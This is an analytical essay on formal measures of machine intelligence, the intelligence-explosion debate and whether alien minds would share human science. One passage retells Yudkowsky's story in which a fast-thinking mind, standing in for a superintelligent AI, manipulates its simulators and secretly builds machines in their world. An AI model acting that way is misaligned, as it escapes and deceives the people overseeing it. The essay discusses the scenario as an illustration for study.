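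The score can never exceed 1. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another, as with the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111. If you keep tossing a coin and write down 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the chance that your sequence starts with a particular program halves with each bit of the program's length, so the chances here are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Your sequence can start with at most one of the programs, so the chances add up to no more than 1. The weights in the formula are chances of this kind, and each mark is between 0 and 1, so the weighted sum of the marks cannot exceed 1.

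AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, achieves the highest possible score. At every turn it considers all the environments consistent with its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because that would require computing K.

The score has a ceiling because it works like a percentage, so the ceiling does not show that intelligence has a limit. For example, an endless list of tasks, each harder than the last, could have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If one machine solves only the first task, a second solves the first two, and so on, their scores are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, and so on. The fortieth machine scores only about a millionth more than the twentieth, though it solves twenty tasks that the twentieth cannot. The number of tasks solved can therefore grow without limit while the score stays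 below 1.

The mathematics of AIXI allows such endless progress. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no computer program reaches AIXI's score, but programs can come as close as you like, for example by storing AIXI's first moves in an enormous table. So no program is the most intelligent, because another always scores higher.

### Choosing the reference machine

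The measure depends on which programming language counts as the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Switching languages changes a string's complexity, K, by no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the string. This is because you can write a program in the new language, called an interpreter, that runs anything written in the old one. Adding the interpreter to an old program gives a new program that prints the same string, so K rises by at most the interpreter's length. The same is true in the other direction. If the interpreter takes up 1,000 bits, the change hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a billion bits.

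It matters much more for the weights, because each bit doubles or halves them. A change of ten bits can multiply a weight by 1,024.

Suppose two agents score zero in all but three environments, whose shortest programs take 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A is excellent in the first environment and poor in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in the first and good in the other two.

| Environment | Original weight | Reversed weight | Agent A | Agent B |
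|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Score with original weights** | | | **0.525** | **0.5** |
| **Score with reversed weights** | | | **0.2625** | **0.65** |

With the original weights, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so A is slightly more intelligent. On another reference machine, the third environment might have a complexity of 1 bit and the first a complexity of 3 bits. Then A scores 0.1125 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2625 and B scores 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.65, so B ranks higher, although neither agent has changed. No environment's complexity has changed by more than 2 bits, which is well within the difference the invariance theorem allows.

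Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change in this way. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machines were simple, but they had no proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that with a suitable reference machine, an agent's performance in any single environment can determine almost all of its score.

Leike and Hutter proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. For any agent, even AIXI, there is an environment that gives no reward after the agent's first move and full reward after any other first move. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. By that machine's measure, the agent scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for every program, even one that does nothing,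 some reference machine puts its score as close as you like to the maximum.

The choice of reference machine also affects how AIXI behaves, because it determines which environments AIXI considers likely at the start. Suppose the machine gives a large weight to a world in which any departure from a certain routine ends all reward forever. AIXI will follow the routine for as long as it expects a reasonable reward from it. It never discovers that it isn't in such a world, because it would have to break the routine to find out. A system that only makes predictions doesn't have this problem, since it sees what happens regardless of what it predicted, and a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for agents like AIXI that have to act.

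Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" reference machine that could be used to exclude the others. An obvious test is whether a machine needs only a short interpreter to run programs for some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard machine. The test is also weak, because in Leike and Hutter's construction, a machine that makes AIXI follow a routine until its expected reward falls to a thousandth needs only ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

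Without weights on environments, we could call one agent more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent meets this condition if we include every environment a computer could simulate, because wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one's action and punishes the other's. (The no-free-lunch theorems reach a related conclusion by giving all environments equal weight.) The environments in Leike and Hutter's proof are highly artificial, and they make no practical difference when a person outperforms a chatbot at every paid job. But ranking all agents on a single scale requires deciding how much each environment counts, and the agents' behaviour alone cannot settle that.

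This also bears on whether all minds share one form of knowledge. Two civilisations could agree on everything A and B can do and still disagree about which is more intelligent if their simplest programming languages were different.

### Hutter's game worlds

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked whether the ceiling on the score rules out an intelligence explosion. He imagined worlds that consist entirely of games. In a world of noughts and crosses, programs soon learn perfect play and can improve no further, however fast computers become. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end and choose the best. No computer can do this in practice, so players could keep improving for a very long time without reaching the limit. Hutter thinks there may be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect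 Go player.

If perfect chess counts as 1, a program's intelligence I can never pass 1. But Hutter notes that we could instead use 1/(1 − I), which turns 0.9 into 10 and 0.99 into 100, and goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. He doubts that this would be a real explosion, because a program at 0.991 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at 0.99. The same conversion turns a success rate into Ord's number of tasks between failures.

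The real world is far richer than chess, and perhaps unlimited. Hutter thinks intelligence in such an open-ended world may or may not have an upper limit. He imagines a society of programs that compete for computing power and become more and more like AIXI. They would all score close to the maximum, but a tiny lead might decide which of them survived. He compares this, in what he calls a weak analogy, to a race decided by a split second. If so, a small difference in score could have enormous consequences, and the score would be a poor guide to which programs end up in control.

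Hutter also distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. Some arguments for a sudden take-off are about speed. If computers double in speed every eighteen months while people design them, and the designers then become programs that run on those computers, the next doublings take eighteen months, nine months, four and a half, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, by which point the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky discusses this calculation but doesn't take its figures literally. Physical limits would stop the process well before the speed became infinite.

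If everything in a simulated world sped up equally, including its inhabitants, they would notice nothing and make the same decisions as before. To people outside, their activity would eventually become too fast to follow and might look like noise. If only one agent sped up, it would have more time to think about each observation, so its decisions might improve. But there is probably a limit to how much it could learn from the same information by thinking longer. A detective who could think for a year between clues would still need the next clue to solve some cases.

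A program's speed does not itself affect its Legg–Hutter score, because the environment waits for each move. Two programs that always make the same moves get the same score, even if one takes a second and the other a century. Real environments rarely wait, so the faster program may be much more capable in practice.

Walsh makes a similar point about speed. Adapting an example from the writer Vernor Vinge, he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has trained a dog for thousands of years, and that old processors were too slow to recognise speech in real time, while faster ones can. Both examples make sense if speed helps only a mind that already has a method it can extend. A chess program can use extra time to look more moves ahead, but a dog that doesn't know what a move is has no method to extend, unless the extra time also lets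 it learn.

People do have such methods, and a large gain in speed could make a human-level mind far more capable without making it any cleverer. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In about 21 hours, it would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. He expects more from better algorithms than from speed, and notes that humans became the dominant species without having the fastest neurons.

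### Walsh on the limits of intelligence

Walsh is confident that machines will surpass us, and in 2016 he expected it within 30 or 40 years. But he thought runaway growth unlikely afterwards, partly because intelligence may have limits. Physics restricts what any machine can do, and he suggests that other limits may emerge from the complexity of intelligence itself. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships, based on a correlation between brain size and group size in primates.

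Dunbar's number, however, is a limit on human brains, and the correlation behind it suggests that a larger brain would have a higher one. A better example is his point about undecidable problems, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. No ordinary computer can solve these in general, however fast or clever it is. Yampolskiy agrees but replies that a machine doesn't need to solve them to be superintelligent, since there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty. The limit still leaves a great deal of room for intelligence above the human level.

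Walsh writes that there is no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to the limit, but also little reason to think that the limit must be far beyond us. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be so far away that machines never reach them in practice, in which case an explosion would look unlimited to us. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive", and answers his point about the limit with Nick Bostrom's claim that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person. But greater speed wouldn't help if even unlimited thinking time brought little improvement.

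Yudkowsky has a better reply, which is that he knows of no reason why building more intelligent minds should suddenly become much harder just above the human level. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and we program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows and to outwit other people. These are signs that the design has obvious room for improvement. They are good evidence against a limit just above us on tasks like arithmetic or programming, where we can see what better performance would look like, but weaker evidence about strategy or persuasion, where the outcome also depends on luck and what other people do.

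Hutter also finds no good argument that people are close to the top. He points out that we are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that nothing suggests the series ends with us. He doubts that people are nearer to the best possible performance than they appear, but he cannot rule it out, because behaviour that seemed irrational has often made sense once observers understood the person's goal. The Legg–Hutter measure does not settle the matter, because nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suspected that the human score might not be much higher than that of some learning algorithms of 2007, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from our own senses.

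## Whether aliens would share our mathematics and physics, 1985–2025

Nobody has met an alien, so any argument about alien science must start from our own. Some of our science may be what any capable inquirer would find, and some may reflect our eyes, hands and history. Two opposite views of how much of our science is universal appeared in the same book in 1985. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that aliens would hit on many of our ideas because good simple ideas are few. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Extraterrestrial Science* that a science depends on the bodies and culture of the beings who develop it.

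### Minsky on simple ideas

Minsky calls his arguments "very weak", but they are unusually concrete. He starts from the premise that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. The features of a scene with 50 features can be combined in about a quadrillion ways, so a mind that stored each scene whole would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. Dividing the scene into objects makes some combinations recur. Aliens would need the ideas of cause and goal for similar reasons, to predict what their actions will do and to decide how to spend their time.

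Minsky's second argument is that when simple processes produce similar results, those results are usually identical. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the smallest Turing machines, which are tables of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape, and watched what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their data and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. A different way of counting would need a much longer table of rules, so Minsky thinks an evolving mind would find ours first.

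Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. If you try to leave out the number 4 and say that 2 and 2 make 5, then 5 has to be even, and after enough repairs you have only renamed the numbers. If you treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 equals 0, and 4 plus 5 equals 3. Minsky says such systems are useless for keeping track of real things, but we use one to add days of the week, with 7 in place of 6.

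As a schoolboy, Minsky searched for an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, and he came to believe that none exists. One does exist if the signs are three directions on a plane, 120 degrees apart. This arithmetic is the complex numbers, which mathematicians had already reached by another route, so the counterexample supports his principle.

The experiment with Turing machines is weaker evidence than it looks, because which machines count as small depends on the format for writing the rules, just as Legg and Hutter's scores depend on the reference machine. Adding one symbol is so simple that small machines would probably do it in any sensible format. Nobody has shown the same for calculus, let alone quantum theory, and Minsky concedes that complicated ideas can have many alternatives.

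Even the prime numbers may not be inevitable. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, raises the possibility of a mathematics built around the opposite of primes, numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. Twelve, for example, has six. The self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan studied such numbers, and a computer program called AM later came up with the same concept. Mathematicians could have emphasised something other than primes, but the example also gives some support to the idea of a shared mathematics, because Ramanujan and AM had very little in common and still arrived at the same alternative.

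### Rescher on other sciences

Rescher describes science as an interaction between nature and the beings who investigate it. Elsewhere he says that the same question about nature has the same answer for everyone, but that creatures with different lives will ask different questions. Intelligent moles might never think of optics, and intelligent porpoises might understand flowing water very well but know nothing about crystals. Beings like jellyfish would meet few solid objects, so they might compare amounts without counting. McGinn, in *Earth Philosophy*, similarly imagines scientists on a liquid or gaseous planet, and adds that such variety would not make scientific truth relative. Sciences that describe different aspects of the same world can all be accurate.

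Rescher also points to human history. People have thought of the sun as a god, a mass of fire and a thermonuclear reactor. Galen explained disease by the balance of fluids in the body and Pasteur by bacteria, so they hardly discussed the same things. But in these cases, one account won once people could test it. So although they are good evidence that inquirers differ before they can test their ideas, they give little reason to think inquirers would still differ after centuries of experiments.

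Human science has also gone well beyond human senses. Physicists study radio waves and magnetic fields, which nobody can sense, and in 2015 they detected gravitational waves that stretched their four-kilometre instruments by less than the width of a proton. Our senses seem to have affected where physics began more than how far it could go. Rescher could answer that our instruments help us pursue questions we were already asking, and that we can't list the questions that never occurred to us.

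### What a superintelligence could learn from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a mind could learn from very little data. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People treat the changes as a string of bits, and after five hours they notice that the string roughly repeats every 16,384 bits. The changes stop after a month and a half, by which time people have a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell.

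After scientists spend years studying the grid, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space; in the other, it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives from the stars, and its first 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, fit the first theory but not the second. The objects have moved slightly, so physicists look for laws of motion. The third grid shows how the movement is changing and leads to a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

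The senders turn out to be not very intelligent beings in another universe who are running ours as a simulation. Three of their days last half a billion years for us, so humanity has about 1,900 years to think for each of their seconds. People use the time to work out the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet and build machines in the senders' world before anyone there suspects anything. The story casts humans as a superintelligent AI and the senders as us.

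Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He writes that an ideal superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But at that rate ten bits could pick out one of about a thousand equally likely hypotheses, and twenty bits one of about a million. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which weighs hypotheses as AIXI does but only makes predictions.

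The superintelligence could plausibly think of Einstein's theory, since Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces about sixty years before Einstein needed it. But it could not tell from three frames whether the theory was right, because they give only two speeds and one acceleration, which fit Newton's theory, Einstein's and countless others. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over one metre. A webcam pixel might cover a millimetre, a million times more. The superintelligence could not find a difference that the camera never recorded by thinking more, though it could ask for a better camera.

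One theory also wins in the story. The two rivals predict different things about the second grid, so it can settle which is right. Scientists often face disagreements like this, and more data often resolve them. But other rival theories make the same predictions about every possible observation, so no further grid could decide between them. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence.

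### Different concepts, same predictions

Classical mechanics has a simple example. Suppose you throw a one-kilogram ball straight up and catch it two seconds later. Isaac Newton's version of mechanics follows the ball from moment to moment. Gravity pulls on the ball, and force equals mass times acceleration, so

m d²y/dt² = −mg,

where m is the mass, y the height and g the strength of gravity. With g rounded to 10 metres per second squared, the ball rises 5 metres and comes down again.

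The version that Joseph-Louis Lagrange developed in the eighteenth century needs no forces here and deals with the whole flight at once. Take every way in which the ball could leave your hand and return to it two seconds later. For each of them, subtract the potential energy from the kinetic energy at every moment, and add up the results over the flight:

S = ∫ (½mv² − mgy) dt.

Here v is the speed, and the total S is called the action. The ball follows the path for which slight variations leave S almost unchanged, and for this throw that is the path with the smallest S. S is −28 for a parabolic path that peaks at 3 metres, about −33.3 for one that peaks at 5 metres, and −28 for one that peaks at 7 metres. The ball therefore rises 5 metres, as in Newton's version.

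In Newton's version, a force acts on the ball now and changes what it does next. In Lagrange's, a property of the entire flight determines the path, so the path seems to depend on where the ball ends up. An alien who had learned only Lagrange's version might have no word for "force". But a physicist can derive Newton's equation from Lagrange's condition and, for forces like gravity, the condition from the equation. Friction fits easily into Newton's version and awkwardly into Lagrange's. The example therefore supports Rescher less than one might expect. It shows that minds could make the same predictions with different basic concepts, but each set of concepts can be translated into the other, and physics students routinely learn both.

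Solomonoff induction does not choose between the two either, because it lets every program that fits the data contribute to the forecast. If a program that computes forces and a program that computes the action always print the same numbers, both keep contributing forever, and their weights depend on the reference machine. Two ideal reasoners could therefore come to agree about every future frame of the apple and still give most weight to different programs.

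The choice of concepts may matter more for later discoveries. In the 1940s, Richard Feynman built a version of quantum mechanics by adding up contributions from all the paths a particle could take, with each contribution depending on the path's action. Physicists who had always thought in terms of whole paths might have found this version sooner, while those who knew only forces might have found it later or never.

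In *The Science Wars* (2023), a physicist would like to say that aliens will believe in the same true laws as we do, but settles for the weaker claim that they will predict the same physical phenomena. Evidence supports that claim, because matter and radiation in distant parts of the universe behave as they do here. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) suggests that alien science might make the same predictions as ours and still be "formally unrecognizable". That is possible, but nobody has produced an example. People devised all the known pairs of theories that make the same predictions, and usually knew the first theory when they built the second. Bohmian mechanics, for instance, uses the same wave equation as standard quantum theory.

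Different concepts that are both accurate are much easier to find. Some biologists define a species by which animals can breed with one another, others by common ancestry, and each definition is useful for different purposes. But the biologists all understand both definitions, so the claim that two sciences could be accurate and also mutually unintelligible needs a further argument.

### Whether aliens need numbers

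One such argument starts from the concept of "one". You can count sheep only if you treat each sheep as separate from the others and from the field. Perhaps this is a habit of human thought, and the world itself is not divided into units. Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms without checking them against nature, so mathematics might be a study of our own minds that happens to help us get around in the world. People who see the golden spiral in a seashell may be projecting it onto the shell. Aliens without a concept of "one" might then have an advanced science without numbers that we could never understand.

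A golden spiral becomes nearly seven times wider with each full turn, but a nautilus shell becomes only about three times wider. People who see a golden spiral in the shell are projecting it there, and anybody with a ruler can find this out. If all mathematics were projection, it is hard to see how measurement could correct such a mistake.

Johannes Kepler's work suggests the same. He first tried to explain the spacing of the planets with the five regular solids and the orbit of Mars with a circle. His best circular model missed Tycho Brahe's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon, so he abandoned it and eventually found the ellipse. Aliens might write the ellipse in another notation, but they would have little freedom to choose a different curve if they wanted to predict where Mars will be.

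Momentum may be another quantity that any physicist would discover. Suppose a two-kilogram cart moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary one-kilogram cart, and the two stick together and move off at 2 metres per second. Their total momentum (mass times velocity) is 6 before and after the collision, while their total mass times velocity squared falls from 18 to 12. Culture does not determine which of these quantities stays the same, and the experiment should come out the same way on any planet.

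Someone who thinks mathematics is human-bound can reply that momentum presupposes position, motion and time, which may be human notions too. But it is hard to imagine creatures building anything without distinguishing one place from another, or before from after. We would also need some reason to call a system without these distinctions a science. Davidson raised the same difficulty about untranslatable languages.

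The human-bound view is reasonable on a smaller point, however. Nature determines which quantities stay constant, but there is some choice in how to divide them up. When two carts bounce apart without losing energy, their total momentum and energy stay the same, and so does any combination of the two, such as one number plus twice the other. Aliens might track unfamiliar combinations, much as a computer program in 2022 produced its own variables for describing moving objects.

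In *How Inevitable Is the Concept of Numbers?* (2021), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram gives a more detailed account of why we count. He calls a process computationally reducible if there is a shortcut to finding its outcome without running every step. If a pattern repeats every three steps, for example, you can find its state at step 1,000 by dividing 1,000 by three and looking at the remainder. Many simple rules produce behaviour with no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what happens at step 1,000 is to run all the steps. Wolfram believes that the universe is mostly like this, with pockets of reducibility, and that creatures like us live and think in those pockets.

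In his proposed theory of physics, the universe is an enormous network that changes by simple rules and contains no coordinates or quantities. We encounter numbers because of how we sample the network. We experience time as a single sequence of moments and take ourselves to remain the same when we move, so we notice the features that are regular enough to count. A different observer might not notice them. For example, a bus company might run a bus every 15 minutes because people can understand a timetable, but a computer with data on where everyone wanted to go could send vehicles along routes that nobody could summarise in a few numbers.

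His theory of physics is speculative, and even if it is right, the network still involves numbers. One rule in his essay replaces two links with three, and anyone who could tell the links apart could count them. The computer that sends out the vehicles also has to avoid putting ninety people on a bus with fifty seats. He makes it plausible that a mind could do without numbers for many purposes, which is a weaker claim than that there is nothing to count.

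Wolfram himself expects any aliens we are likely to meet to differ less from us. To arrive in a starship, they would need a view of the universe fairly close to ours, and that might make numbers inevitable for them. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) similarly argues that the search for signals from space need only consider aliens enough like us to build radio or laser transmitters, which takes a good deal of shared thinking. This is sensible advice for astronomers, but the fact that radio builders must know some electromagnetism doesn't tell us what minds that never wanted a radio would know.

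How many such minds exist depends on what counts as a mind. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram writes that the weather performs sophisticated computations and that we could regard it as an alien intelligence, though one without human purposes. In 1985, Minsky had considered storms and streams and argued that if we can't say how their intelligence resembles ours, we should not use the same word. Minsky's restriction is the useful one for the question of shared knowledge, because a storm does not predict anything and so has no physics that could agree or disagree with ours.

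*On Math, Matter and Mind* includes the objection that if we met aliens whose mathematics matched ours, this might only mean that our minds are alike in some respects. We would also decide which of their writings to call mathematics, and we would naturally choose the ones that looked familiar. The objection is fair against anyone who wants to prove that numbers exist independently of minds. It matters less to the question of whether minds share knowledge, since minds alike in this respect would share some, whatever the reason for the likeness.

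### Wolpert on what we cannot imagine

In his 2022 essay *What Can We Know About That We Cannot Even Imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert notes that everything people have ever written in mathematics and science consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Even a very long proof ends, and somebody can check it line by line. Wolpert asks whether reality happens to suit this format or whether the format limits what we can think of. He suspects that it does limit us, because human mathematics grew out of human language, which he considers a very restricted tool.

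Minsky's argument does not answer this. He and Bobrow searched through Turing machines, each of which is a finite table of symbols, so they could not have found any kind of knowledge that cannot take that form. Solomonoff induction has the same limit because it considers only hypotheses that a computer can simulate.

But this doubt is difficult to pursue, because any example Wolpert could write down of knowledge that finite strings of symbols cannot express would itself be a finite string of symbols, and so would not be an example. It is also somewhat reassuring that mathematicians have reasoned about infinite sets and endless decimals in proofs of a few pages, so finite notation can describe much that is infinite. The essay consists largely of questions, and these can be good questions without showing that anything lies beyond our imagination.

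### Technology without physics

Rescher held that intelligent beings need not develop natural science at all. The physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner add that even aliens with advanced technology might lack it. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, an extract from their 2025 book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?*, they point out how much people achieved without it. Egyptians built the pyramids without modern mechanics, smiths made fine swords without a theory of metals, and brewers and bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone saw it through a microscope. Perhaps aliens could cross the galaxy with machines they had improved by trial and error but could not explain.

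Whiteson and Warner admit that understanding speeds up invention, and they say only that science "might not be strictly necessary". Trial and error would probably work less well for starships than for swords. A smith can ruin a hundred blades and learn from each, but a crew that misses another star by a degree may never report back, and each attempt would take years or centuries. Trial and error works best where failures are minor and quick, so it is an unlikely route to interstellar travel, though perhaps not impossible for very patient beings.

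They also doubt that our kind of science was bound to develop. For well over a thousand years, European scholars accepted Aristotle's teaching that heavy things naturally fall straight down. Dropping a rock on a moving boat is enough to test this. The rock lands at your feet, so someone on the shore sees it move forwards as well as down. If clever people can go so long without trying such a test, others might never make a habit of experiments. But the extract also describes how Madhava of Sangamagrama's school in Kerala, in southern India, developed infinite series and parts of calculus centuries before Newton and Leibniz. Separate human traditions sometimes arrived at the same mathematics, though they had the same kind of brain, so this is only mild evidence about aliens.

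Whiteson and Warner think the important question is whether aliens would share our wish to understand nature, and they say we cannot know until we meet some. In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, Whiteson argues that if alien physics turned out to be different, then our theories are less objective and universal than we tend to believe. Whether that follows depends on how alien physics differs. We would have good reason to trust Newton less if aliens made better predictions with concepts we couldn't follow, but no reason to if they only used the action in place of forces.

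### Cartwright's patchwork

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts what the dispute has so far assumed, that there is a single human physics for aliens to share. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that the laws of physics hold where conditions resemble our models, mostly inside laboratories, machines and a few naturally orderly systems such as the planets. She borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote carried by the wind across a square in Vienna. Mechanics describes a falling stone very well, but nobody has a model that gives the forces on the banknote from moment to moment and predicts where it will land. Most physicists assume the same laws govern it anyway, which Cartwright thinks goes beyond the evidence. She sees science as a patchwork of laws that each cover some kinds of situation, and thinks parts of the world may fall under no law at all.

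If she is right, Rescher's position becomes stronger. Two civilisations would share the laws of the situations that both had created or studied. Aliens who built radios would know how radios work, and we could talk to them about that. But their knowledge need not lead them to anything else we know, because there might be no single underlying system for both of us to uncover. Each civilisation could have patches of knowledge that the other lacks.

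The banknote is not very good evidence for a patchwork, however. Someone who thinks that one set of laws covers everything would also expect the banknote to be unpredictable, because its path depends on tiny details of the air that nobody can measure. Physics has also succeeded in joining up separate subjects, which counts against Cartwright. In the 1860s, when optics and electricity were still separate subjects, James Clerk Maxwell used electrical measurements to calculate how fast electromagnetic waves should travel, and the answer was close to the measured speed of light. If Rescher's moles ever experimented with batteries and magnets, they could do the same calculation and learn about waves they could not see.

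## Whether intelligence is one scale or a human category, 2017–2026

Rescher suspected that our science reflects our bodies and our history, and the same may be true of our concept of intelligence. Forecasts of superintelligence usually rank animals, people and future machines on a single scale that extends far above human intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly disputed this view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, that human minds are not general, that copying human thought in silicon will cost too much, that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and that progress depends on more than intelligence.

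### Kelly's five objections

Kelly compares the line to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish near the bottom and humans at the top. Every species alive today has about three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so in that sense a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He thinks ranking minds this way is the same mistake. Nobody can arrange a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though most of its other abilities are far weaker than ours. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

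Even if intelligence has many dimensions, some pairs of minds can still be ranked, though others can't. Suppose we score memory, arithmetic and planning out of ten, and give a person 4, 3 and 8 and a squirrel 9, 0 and 2. Which of them ranks higher depends on how much weight we give memory compared with planning. But a machine with 10, 10 and 9 ranks above the person whatever the weights, because it scores higher on all three.

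Kelly's second objection would rule out the machine with 10, 10 and 9. He argues that designers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He sees the human mind as a specialist that evolved to survive on this planet.

But trade-offs apply among designs with the same resources. A brain with 100 units to divide between two abilities can't put 100 into both. A machine with 1,000 units can put 500 into each and outdo even a brain that puts all 100 into one. Our brains also had to work within the limits on size and power that Carlsmith listed. Engineers have to pay for chips and electricity instead, and there is no obvious reason those costs should stop a machine just before it overtakes us.

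A system can also contain specialists. Kelly notes that machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, though no single machine beats a person at everything. A factory owner who has all of these machines doesn't need one that does everything. Software could likewise handle intellectual work by passing each task to the right program.

The third objection concerns whether machines can think like people. Any universal computer can run any program, given unlimited memory and time, so in principle silicon could do whatever a brain does. Kelly replies that no real computer has unlimited memory or time, and that different materials are good at different kinds of thinking. He expects a very humanlike mind to need something like living tissue, which he thinks would cost more to make than having a child. He may be right about imitating human thought, but Deep Blue beat the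 world chess champion without doing so. If Kelly is right, machines are less likely to share our form of knowledge, though their capability could still keep growing. He considers their different way of thinking their main benefit.

Kelly's fourth objection is that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason is probably finite too, and he asks why we couldn't already be at the maximum. Physicists don't know whether space is finite. Speed does have a limit, but light travels about 24 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter, so we can't infer from the existence of a limit that we are close to it. Kelly himself says that calculators and search engines already exceed us at arithmetic and memory, so we can't be at the maximum in those abilities.

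His last objection concerns what intelligence can achieve. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designer. Progress could therefore slow down while machines kept getting more intelligent. Forecasters should take this seriously, but it doesn't limit intelligence itself.

### Chollet on surroundings and efficiency

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, also argued in 2017 against an intelligence explosion. He held that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, which also includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain that grew up in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. Most of what people can do depends on language, books and tools that others made, so a better brain alone would not achieve much.

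The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) within weeks of Chollet's essay. The reply argues that surroundings matter but don't fully explain intelligence. Chimpanzees raised in human homes had much the same surroundings as children, yet none learned long division. An AI system would also have our books and tools from the beginning.

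Chollet also argues that people with exceptional IQs rarely achieve exceptional things. A participant in an online discussion, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly points out that millions of people have IQs above 150 and asks how many have won a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal. Almost none have, but winners are rare in any large group. About one person in 2,300 scores above 150, so if only a tenth of laureates did, people in that group would still be more than 200 times as likely as the average person to win.

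Chollet later put more weight on efficiency. In 2019, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two students with the same background pass an exam, one after ten hours of study and the other after a hundred, the first is more intelligent in this sense. Under this definition, a system doesn't count as more intelligent just because its designers gave it more practice.

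Efficiency has an optimum, since nobody can learn more from data than the data contain. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a later post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. According to Towell, Chollet thinks people are already close to the optimum.

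Even if they are, capability may have no such ceiling. A power station that turns 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity can never double its efficiency, but its owner can double the output by building a second one. Similarly, a machine that learned no more from each book than a person does could still learn more overall by reading a million of them. Chollet treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence, and adds that people can mostly get these advantages from tools such as notebooks.

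Towell objects that a notebook can hold 500 quantities, but its owner can still consider only about seven at once and will miss a pattern that depends on all 500. His example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem people had worked on for decades. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is one more tool because people built it. But it is an unusual tool, because its users get a predicted shape without learning the pattern behind it.

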